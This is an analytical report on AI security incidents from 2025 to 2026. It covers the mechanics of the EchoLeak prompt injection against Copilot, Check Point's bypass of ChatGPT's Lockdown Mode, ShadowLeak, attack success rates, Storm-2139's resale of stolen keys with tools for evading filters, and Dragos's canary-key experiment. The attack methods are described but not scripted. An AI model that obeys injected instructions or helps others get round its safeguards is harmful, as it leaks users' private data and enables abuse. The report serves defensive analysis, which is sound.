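Google published reports in February, May, September and November 2026. Its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins at other companies, so Google can draw on more than its own model's logs. The May report names many of the groups and much of the malicious software involved. It also describes an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown flaw. Criminals had probably developed the tool with AI, though Google did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. A developer that watched only its own accounts would not have found the tool. Google warned the maker of the vulnerable software, and the warning may have prevented a mass attack.

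Microsoft wrote its first such report with OpenAI in 2024. It published *AI as tradecraft* in March 2026 and a follow-up in April. The March report covers attackers' use of AI in general and draws on observations by Microsoft's threat researchers. They had seen attackers experiment with AI agents but not yet use them at scale, partly because the agents were unreliable.

That was four months after Anthropic announced a large attack carried out mostly by agents. OpenAI had also written in October 2025 that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models. These statements don't necessarily conflict, since each company sees different traffic and the others might not see a campaign run through Claude. By the autumn of 2026 the companies' reports agreed more closely. Anthropic wrote in September that every class of attacker it investigated had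 adopted GTG-1002's way of working. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported the same month that Google had found criminals and state-backed groups increasingly using AI to automate their attacks. In the title of its November report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attacks using agents as having crossed "a significant threshold".

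The public usually learns of misuse weeks or months after it happens. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of February 12, 2026 covered the last quarter of 2025, so its findings were six weeks to four and a half months old. Anthropic published the espionage case after two months, but its next collection of cases appeared on September 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Some of that activity had ended in December 2025. Network addresses that are nine months old are of little use to defenders, because attackers change servers often.

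Private warnings can go out much faster. Anthropic shares information with authorities, industry partners and some victims, and Google works with law enforcement. OpenAI bans accounts and shares what it learns "where appropriate". None of these statements commits the company to a deadline or a list of recipients.

Sharing information between developers matters because attackers use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese propagandist who did this and notes that attackers may switch models at different stages of their work. Each developer might then see too few suspicious requests to act. No developer can see what an attacker does with a downloaded model, and OpenAI reports that China's covert online operations favour using these.

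### How long to keep the records

To add up flags, a developer must keep some record of them. It could keep only a running count for each account, which would reveal little about ordinary users. But investigators who found a suspicious account could not read its requests, and so could not identify or warn the victims.

The usual retention period of about 30 days is too short for some campaigns. ShinyHunters, a criminal group in Anthropic's September report, used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and the French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month. If a developer with a 30-day limit had noticed the activist only at the end, the earliest records would have been close to deletion. A patient attacker can work even more slowly. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping flagged conversations longer, but that doesn't help with requests that looked harmless when they arrived.

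Storing prompts for longer increases the risk to other users, because prompts can contain medical questions, trade secrets or a company's source code that thieves might target. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, allows companies to process personal data for security, but only for as long as that purpose requires. A developer therefore needs a more specific reason for the period it chooses than the possibility of a patient attacker, which would justify almost any period.

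The misuse reports show how much investigators can learn about a user. Anthropic's September report identifies two members of a Chinese hacking group as undergraduates and mentions that one was interviewing for a job. OpenAI's June report summarises work reports that operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. If the system wrongly flags a security tester, investigators could read that person's conversations in the same way.

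Account-level monitoring requires a developer to store more data, but it can be better for privacy in one respect because the developer reads far less of that data. In the example above, a developer that reviewed every flagged request would read about 500,000 harmless ones, while one that reviewed only accounts with ten flags would read almost none.

Customers with zero data retention give up most of this protection. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would restore some of it, but would work less well against an attacker using keys stolen from ten companies, unless some of the system's findings can be compared across companies.

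## Prompt injection that leaks data: EchoLeak and the ChatGPT Lockdown Mode flaw

In the espionage campaign, the attackers held the accounts, so Anthropic could look for accounts that behaved suspiciously. Looking for suspicious accounts works badly against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. The attacker sends an email or publishes a web page, waits for someone's AI assistant to read it, and may never open an account with the developer.

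### Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, can answer questions about a company's own documents. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's emails and files for the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, alongside the developer's standing instructions and the user's question. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it can follow one in a retrieved email as if it came from the user.

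Developers can mark where each part of the input begins and ends, but the model receives these marks as more text. It has learned only from examples to give some parts more authority than others, and this training can fail on unfamiliar wording. In 2023, for example, people got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its entire system prompt (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026).

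Those people typed their instructions into the chat themselves. The same year, Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). This indirect form is more dangerous to users, who may not know the text is there.

### The three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the model has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

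| Condition removed | Example | Why the theft fails | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | An assistant that reads the web but not the user's files | The model has no secrets to send | It cannot help with the user's own documents |
| Untrusted content | An assistant that reads only documents written by trusted colleagues | The attacker cannot get instructions to the model | It ignores emails from customers |
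| Channel to the outside | An assistant that cannot send messages or contact outside servers | The data stays in the conversation | It cannot browse the live web or act in other services |

These conditions are harder to remove than they appear in the table. A mailbox contains private data and messages from strangers, so an assistant that reads email usually meets the first two. The channel can also be hard to spot. When an answer includes an image from another website, the user's browser fetches it from that site, and the address it requests can contain stolen text.

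Removing a condition also prevents only data theft. An injected instruction could still make the model give a wrong answer, or delete files if it has permission.

### How EchoLeak worked

EchoLeak met all three conditions. Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI products, found the flaw after about three months of reverse-engineering Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The attacker only had to send an ordinary-looking email to an employee of the target company. Copilot could read that employee's mailbox, stored files and chat history, and the company's internal sites.

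When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. The email's instructions then made the model put sensitive information into the address of an outside image, and displaying the answer sent the information out. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Aim's own account, describes four protections that failed:

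- **The injection classifier** was supposed to catch malicious instructions before they reached the model. It missed these because they read like a request to a human colleague.
- **The link filter** removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them.
- **The browser's list of approved sites** blocked images from the attacker's server. However, one of Microsoft's own services was on the list and would fetch outside addresses on request.
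- **The source references** normally tell users which documents Copilot drew on. The email got the model to leave itself out.

Anything in the model's input could leak, including the earlier conversation, the documents Copilot had just retrieved, and the names of the user and organisation. Nothing outside that input was exposed, so the attacker could not download the whole mailbox. But Aim had written the email to match searches on many subjects, and its instructions requested the most sensitive item available.

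Aim called this a zero-click attack. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question. Goldman's article suggests that the victim need not do anything, because it describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. Reddy and Gujral assume that the victim at least occasionally uses Copilot, which fits Ravia's technical description better.

People also disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from a working product, but Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products and described EchoLeak as an extended variant of them. Aim's main advance was probably making the attack work without the victim directing the assistant to a malicious document or clicking on a link. There is no public evidence that anyone except the researchers used it.

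### Disclosure, severity and the fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and deployed a complete fix on its own servers that month. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing, and the public learned of the flaw on June 11.

Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a flaw of this kind. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. The delay left customers exposed, and Ravia writes that no setting available to their administrators would have prevented the attack.

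GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists two CVSS severity scores for EchoLeak. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). Both gave it 3.9 points for ease of exploitation, but they disagreed about the harm it could cause.

NVD counted only the loss of confidential data. Microsoft added a limited ability to alter data, and judged that the attack reached beyond the faulty component into other systems. In the CVSS formula, that second judgement raises the impact score and also multiplies the total by 1.08:

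- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Microsoft's judgement seems better on this point, because an email to Copilot could expose files stored elsewhere in the company. Both scores are based on the attack needing no action from the user, so they are slightly too high if someone has to ask Copilot a question first.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw "before our customers were impacted". Aim said only that it knew of no victims. CISA's entry in the CVE record, added three days after publication, also lists no exploitation but gives no evidence. Microsoft was in the best position to check, but did not say in its statement which records it had searched. Microsoft's claim is plausible because Aim kept the method secret until the fix, but another group could have found the flaw independently.

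According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft changed Copilot to remove more kinds of links and images from outside content. It also reportedly gave customers options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. These changes restrict the untrusted content Copilot uses and the channel for leaking data, but they do not give the model a reliable way to recognise an injected instruction.

### What ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts

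With Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, OpenAI took a more systematic approach to the channel through which data leaks out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company launched it for large organisations on February 13 and extended it to personal accounts from June 4. It was meant for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

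With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode turns off deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT works through longer tasks by itself, and restricts images in answers. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* adds that ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis and that users cannot approve network access for code written in Canvas, its editing workspace.

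Lockdown Mode does not prevent injected instructions from reaching the model through an uploaded file or a stored web page. It also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and some of those apps could still let data out. OpenAI says it cannot guarantee that no data will leak.

Willison approved of the design because ordinary code enforces the restrictions. An attacker cannot override that code with a persuasive prompt, as might be possible with an AI system that judged each request. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI's launch post largely supports him, since the company acknowledges there that the industry's protections do not yet fully address the risks of some network features.

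### How Check Point got round it

On November 5, 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a way to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) traces the flaw to the previews ChatGPT can display in a conversation when it writes code for a web page. Each preview runs in a sandbox, which should prevent it from reading the rest of the application or contacting outside servers without the user's consent.

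The sandbox's permissions allowed pop-up windows to open outside it. ChatGPT blocked the direct way of opening one, but Check Point found an indirect way. The sandbox's restrictions didn't apply to the new window, so it could send chat messages to an attacker despite Lockdown Mode. It could also display a fake ChatGPT update to trick the user into installing malicious software.

An attack could begin with a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone can build). In the desktop application, the attack could leak data without the user clicking anything.

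OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 48 days before the public disclosure. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the change on its servers. Check Point then retested the product and confirmed the fix, according to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026), a post on a small security company's blog. A retest by Check Point is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but this account of it is second-hand. The press accounts do not date Check Point's original report, so it is unclear how quickly OpenAI responded.

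Researchers had found other security gaps in the systems around the model that year. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A week before the Lockdown Mode disclosure, Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the preview component that could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared chat and its preview.

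Lockdown Mode relies on OpenAI finding every such path. These reports suggest there are many, though OpenAI can close each one with an ordinary code change.

### Training models to resist, and how well it works

Developers can also train a model on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them. This can protect users without switching off useful features. Developers now publish how often attacks still work, though their test designs differ widely.

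OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by self-play and rewarded for successful attacks. In results added to the GPT-5.6 system card on August 3, 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, in which instructions are hidden in material from tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports slightly lower success rates for indirect attacks on two other versions of the model, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

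Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates its results by how the model is used and by the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks never worked in a restricted programming environment but often did when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. For the earlier Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which used attacks it considered very strong.

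| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming, without extra safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with extra safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
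| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct attacks | 0.05% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | – |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate is close to this after ten attempts but far lower after a hundred. Some combinations of task and attack probably fail however often the attacker tries, while others succeed within a few attempts. The same pattern appears in Opus 4.6's graphical test, where independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have reached 86% after ten.

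An attacker can easily make many attempts by emailing thousands of employees, so even OpenAI's 3.77% would not be reassuring without other protections. But these percentages don't measure the chance of a real breach, because the attacker also needs useful private data and a working channel to send it out.

Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and said the same holds for Fable 5. But on Anthropic's own programming and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so the improvement was not uniform. OpenAI measured its low rates using GPT-Red, an attacker it built itself, and people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

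### Filters, restrictions and confirmation

A filter can screen incoming text for injected instructions before the model reads it. EchoLeak shows that these instructions can be hard to detect, because a request that would be normal between colleagues may be an attack when an assistant reads it. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training these filters. Filters are still worth having because they stop low-effort attacks and can alert a security team.

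Fixes aimed at one technique can also be bypassed. In 2025 the security company Radware found ShadowLeak, an attack that used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research send out data from a connected Gmail account. OpenAI blocked it, but Radware later found a way round the fix "with modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The revised attack could also plant entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, which let it persist after the conversation ended.

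Restrictions on what the model can do are more reliable because they are designed on the assumption that it will sometimes obey an attacker. Gruss wants a clearer separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, either inside the models or in the applications built on them. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text so that the model treats it as information only, but this protection depends on the model respecting the label. They also propose access rules based on where text came from. Ordinary code could enforce these, as it could the NCSC's suggestion of withholding privileged tools while a model reads strangers' email.

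But an employee may want the assistant to read a customer's message, look up the order and send a reply, which requires all three conditions. The developer could divide the work so that a model with no access to private files reads the message first and passes on only an order number. This would protect the files well but would not work for open-ended requests that nobody had planned for.

The application could instead ask the user to approve each outgoing action. This can work for rare and obvious actions, such as sending money. It works less well when an assistant asks dozens of times a day, because people approve requests without reading them, and most users learn very little from a request to load a web address. With EchoLeak, the user had nothing to approve, since browsers load images automatically. Lockdown Mode removes the option to approve network access in Canvas, which suggests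 that OpenAI also has doubts about approval, at least for users at high risk.

Sensitive work should therefore rely first on restrictions enforced by code, with training and filters to reduce how often those restrictions are needed. Most users will not accept all of Lockdown Mode's limits, so the success rates of attacks on the model matter much more for them.

### CVE numbers and silent fixes

Microsoft used to publish CVE numbers for flaws in its cloud services mainly when customers had to act, according to its *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). In June 2024 it promised to issue numbers for all critical cloud flaws, even if customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) cites new CVE rules, which encourage publication if a flaw could cause significant harm or requires others to act or assess their risk.

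EchoLeak received a CVE number under this policy. Microsoft reserved the number on April 9, 2025, about two months before publication. The policy covers only critical flaws, so the disagreement over EchoLeak's severity could have mattered. If Microsoft had rated it high, as NVD did, the company might have been free to fix the flaw silently.

OpenAI still generally issues CVE numbers only for software that users install, as with NVD's *CVE-2026-11326*, which covers its Atlas browser and includes an instruction to upgrade. Its policy is limited to flaws discovered by people outside its normal internal security work, so customers may never learn of flaws that its own staff find and fix. Both leaks from ChatGPT in the table below became public because outside researchers published them.

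| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Made public | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 11, 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | September 2025 | None reported |
| Lockdown Mode flaw, ChatGPT | Not given in press accounts | September 18, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | None reported |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the report and fix dates for ShadowLeak.

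Even when a flaw has a CVE number, customers can find out that they were exposed but not whether anyone took their data. Microsoft describes EchoLeak in one sentence, as a flaw that an attacker could use to disclose information over a network. The record lists no affected version because all customers of a hosted service use whatever version Microsoft is running. For other cloud flaws, BeyondMachines' *Microsoft patches critical flaws in core Cloud Services* quotes Microsoft's standard notice, which says that the company has fully mitigated the problem and published it only for transparency.

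The catalogue's automated tools also work poorly for hosted products. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, EPSS still gave it an estimated 7% chance of being exploited within 30 days, higher than for 94% of listed flaws.

Customers who want to investigate have to rely on their own records, which may be incomplete. With ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browsers and network monitoring might have no record of it. The malicious email might still be in the mailbox, but staff would need to know what to look for. Aim's detailed publication was far more useful for this than Microsoft's CVE entry. Some ChatGPT business customers can also review logs of app use and shared data, which could reveal an unexpected transfer, but people with personal accounts have much less information to check.

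## Stolen API keys and resold access: the Storm-2139 case

Prompt injection interferes with a session the customer started, whereas a thief with the customer's API key can start new sessions, and the provider's records will attribute them all to the customer. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, accusing it of building a business on stolen keys.

### How the business worked

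Most of the public information about the case comes from Microsoft. Its February 2025 statement, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, divides the group into creators, providers and users. Creators built tools to bypass the safeguards of AI services. Providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. Users made material that the AI services forbid, much of it non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

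Microsoft alleges that members of Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials that had leaked into public sources, used them to enter the customers' accounts, and resold the access with detailed instructions for producing harmful content. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the affected services included Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

The group therefore combined two kinds of breach. The stolen keys let buyers avoid using their own accounts, which Microsoft could have traced and closed, and the evasion tools got the model to fulfil requests it would otherwise have refused.

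Microsoft also writes that members "altered the capabilities" of the services. This phrase probably means that their tools evaded the filters, since a customer's key gives no access to a model's weights.

Microsoft published a screenshot of one email to its lawyers that described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Such a proxy is a server that forwards many people's requests using API keys they never see. The email also suggested that the operation might have stolen millions from Azure. Neither figure is reliable, because several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members of the operation trying to blame one another.

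### The lawsuit

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. The filings became public in January 2025.

Microsoft says the first filing helped it learn more about the group. In February it amended its complaint to name four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer suspects to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

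Microsoft called the four defendants the primary developers of the tools, but its chart of the group lists only one of them as a creator and the other three as providers. If the chart is right, the suit mostly named sellers, and any toolmaker it left out could supply new ones.

After the seizure, members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft considers the reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent. It shows that members were alarmed, but it is weak evidence that stolen access became harder to buy. Microsoft gave no figures for stolen keys or abusive requests before and after the seizure. Taking down a website also doesn't disable the stolen keys. Anyone with a copy can use them until the provider or the customer revokes them.

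In its February statement, Microsoft did not explain how it first noticed the group, when it revoked the stolen keys, or whether it refunded the customers. Other providers and customers would have found those details more useful than the defendants' names. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a final judgment, and it is unclear whether its referrals led to any arrests. Its description of the group is therefore best read as one party's allegations, though they were strong enough for the court to grant an injunction.

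### Why the logs point to the wrong person

Suppose a provider finds that an engineering firm's account has been producing sexual images of celebrities. A thief may be using the firm's API key, though the firm is the obvious suspect. If the provider suspends the account, it stops any thief but also shuts down whatever the firm had built on the model. If it asks the firm first, a thief can carry on in the meantime, and a guilty firm could claim that someone stole its key.

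Comparing the firm's software logs with the provider's records can help identify a thief's requests. Requests from the firm's software should appear in both, so any that appear only in the provider's records may be a thief's. But a small firm may not keep such logs, and an employee who copied the key would leave the same mismatch as an outsider.

Identity checks don't help much against stolen keys, because the thief is using the account of a customer who has already passed them. CNAS suggested limiting a model to users with verified identities after a serious jailbreak. This would exclude anonymous buyers with their own accounts, but not someone using a verified company's key. Relying more on customer vetting would also make a vetted customer's key more valuable to thieves.

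Revoking the key is the right remedy, but every program that uses it stops working until someone installs a new one. A company that has shared one key among many programs may not know which ones use it. Some companies route all their AI traffic through a single gateway. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that one popular gateway, LiteLLM, can hold keys for every model provider it connects to. A thief who breaks into it could spread the stolen use across several providers, each of which would see only its own part.

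### Signals of a stolen key

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment in August and September 2026 that recorded the first moments after a theft. It used a group of honeypots, computers set up to attract attackers, which contained files that seemed to hold credentials for Amazon's cloud. The credentials were canary tokens, fake keys that alert their owner when anyone tries to use them.

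Over six days, an operator using six rented machines took 53 of these keys. The first machine, in Tokyo, collected 17 sets. Within ten seconds, someone was trying them on Amazon's Bedrock service by sending requests to its cheapest generative model. The operator was probably checking which keys worked before using or selling them.

A small test request like this would not trigger an alarm based on volume, but it comes from an unfamiliar place and may be the account's first use of an AI model. Ten seconds is too short for a person to react, so only an automatic block could stop the thief at this stage. The keys gave no access to anything, so the experiment can't show what the operator would have done next.

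Once a thief starts selling access, other signals should appear. All of them have innocent explanations too.

| Signal | Why a thief might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from a new country or network | The thief uses rented machines | The customer has moved its software to another data centre |
| First use of a model or service | The thief is testing what the key can reach | The customer has started a new project |
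| Sudden rise in volume | The thief is serving many buyers | The customer has launched a product |
| Steady use at all hours | The buyers live in different time zones | The customer runs large jobs overnight |
| Content unrelated to the customer's business | The buyers have purposes of their own | Members of the public are misusing the customer's chatbot |

The provider can see the first four signals in its usage records without reading any prompts. To detect the fifth, a classifier or a person has to examine the requests themselves. The customer can rule out innocent explanations much more easily than the provider can, so the provider and customer usually have to work together.

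The customer also has a strong reason to look for stolen use, because it pays for that use unless the provider agrees to cancel the charges. The provider has a weaker incentive, because stolen use looks like revenue until someone disputes the charges.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how soon the company notices. Suppose a company normally spends $100 a day on a model, and a reseller's use adds $2,000 a day. If the company notices only when the monthly bill arrives, it could owe an extra $60,000. A daily spending alert would limit the loss to about $2,000.

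But a reseller with 100 stolen keys could take $20 a day from each and have just as much to sell. Each owner's bill would rise by 20%, which ordinary business could easily explain, and each would lose $7,300 over a year. To catch this, the provider would have to notice that 100 unrelated customers had begun sending requests from the same network, much as it might group an attacker's own accounts.

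A stolen key can keep working for weeks, as happened with the one ShinyHunters used. Customers can reduce the damage in advance by setting spending limits, giving each program its own key, and accepting requests only from their own network addresses where the provider allows it.

### The British warning of November 2026

Illicit resale still worried governments almost two years after Microsoft's suit. On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It wrote that attackers were using automated hacking frameworks, originally designed for red teaming, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

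An attacker who downloads an open model avoids monitoring by a provider, but has to find the computing power to run it. Resold access can give the attacker immediate use of a stronger hosted model, with requests that appear under another customer's name. The provider can still see those requests and block them if it recognises an attack.

The NCSC wrote that AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that the weaknesses typical attackers exploited were familiar. It did not claim that AI had given these attackers new abilities. Resold access fits this pattern because it lowers the price of something an attacker could otherwise have bought.

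The phrase "illegal API resellers" could cover both people who sell stolen keys and people who open accounts under false names. A provider can close a fraudulent account, but when a key is stolen it also needs to warn the customer and replace the key. Resellers also supply companies that want to copy a model's abilities, and those companies may need far more traffic than a single hacker.

### The Dragos experiment

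Buyers of resold access risk exposing their prompts, because anyone who forwards a prompt can read it. Many lawful services carry the same risk. Aggregators such as OpenRouter let a programmer use many models through one API and pass each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model. Some requests then pass through other companies before they reach the machine that processes them.

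Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, tested what happens to prompts along the way. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on November 19. Between July and November, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon keys tied to an empty account, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the privacy news site anoni.net. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some secrets were server passwords or references to private code.

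The researchers put each secret into one prompt, sent that prompt to one provider and never used the secret again. They also controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If someone tried a secret, the researchers could look up which prompt it came from and which provider they had sent that prompt to.

Sending many prompts helps because a thief may try only a few of the keys. Suppose a thief tests 1% of them, chosen at random. If the thief has stolen 50 of the prompts, the chance that the researchers see at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 500 stolen prompts, it rises to more than 99%. However many prompts they sent, the researchers would not detect a thief who reads prompts for trade secrets and never tries the keys, so the experiment can show that a leak occurred but cannot rule one out.

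#### Providers that attackers had entered

Dragos found signs of break-ins at three or more providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that none of the providers knew until the researchers contacted them, and that the earliest break-in dated back to mid-July.

The Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that attackers at one provider took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and that someone tested some of the keys within hours. At the other two providers, the stolen prompts included some marked for zero data retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the explanation that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it, even if the provider deletes it immediately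 afterwards.

These thefts can also lead to more stolen accounts. The bait included Amazon keys, the same kind of credential that the honeypot operator tried on Bedrock. A programmer who pastes a real key into a prompt could be paying for a stranger's use of AI.

#### Resellers that read the prompts

On some marketplaces, the seller who offers the lowest price receives the customer's request and arranges for a model to answer it. Sellers could switch on logging, then read and keep customers' prompts without breaking into any system. The sellers the researchers traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried the planted passwords one after another on the researchers' test servers.

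Dragos's finding shows that these sellers had access to everything the customer sent and that some of them abused it. Better security at the company running the model would not have helped, because the sellers were supposed to receive the prompts. The finding does not show that the sellers were using stolen keys, which Microsoft alleges Storm-2139 did. Dragos did not name the marketplace or link it to OpenRouter.

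#### Automated visits to web addresses

Dragos also found that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory had fetched the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection. This is weaker evidence of harm than an attempt to use a key, since software can open an address without anyone reading the prompt.

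On November 24, MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded to OpenRouter's announcement by saying that its security monitoring system had copied links from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. It switched the system off for the affected routes and deleted the stored links. MiniMax found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked. However, opening a private link can expose a document or use up a link that works only once.

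#### What OpenRouter and the providers did

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) appeared three days after the Dragos report. The company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, including some that had not failed a test, as a precaution. Endpoints are the entry points through which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected and began adapting the researchers' method for regular use. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter.

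OpenRouter's decision to act on the main findings supports them, because it lost suppliers by doing so. Some providers also published their own notices. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that one of them, Together, disclosed a leak of prompts in June and July 2026. Dragos did not name the three breached providers, so it is unclear whether Together was among them. By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed either.

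This silence is a problem for customers who dealt with the breached providers directly. OpenRouter could warn only its own users, so these customers depended on the providers to tell them. Anyone whose prompts contained real keys needed to replace those keys quickly. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as leaked and to revoke exposed keys.

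OpenRouter lets programmers restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints, but its default setting allows providers that may store data. Opting out of training excludes only providers that train on the data. Dragos recommends choosing providers individually, checking that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding resale marketplaces. It also suggests that companies plant canary keys in their own prompts. These keys have almost no innocent use, so even one attempt to use them is worth investigating.

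## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

Developers give workers at outside companies access to their models so that they can help train and test them. In April 2026, a small group reportedly used one such worker's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, without needing to steal a customer's key or enter Anthropic's own network. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability.

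### What Anthropic was protecting

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations had access. Anthropic restricted access to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

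Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In one test it combined four browser flaws to escape the sandboxes that confine a web page. Engineers with no security training asked it to write exploits overnight and had working ones in the morning.

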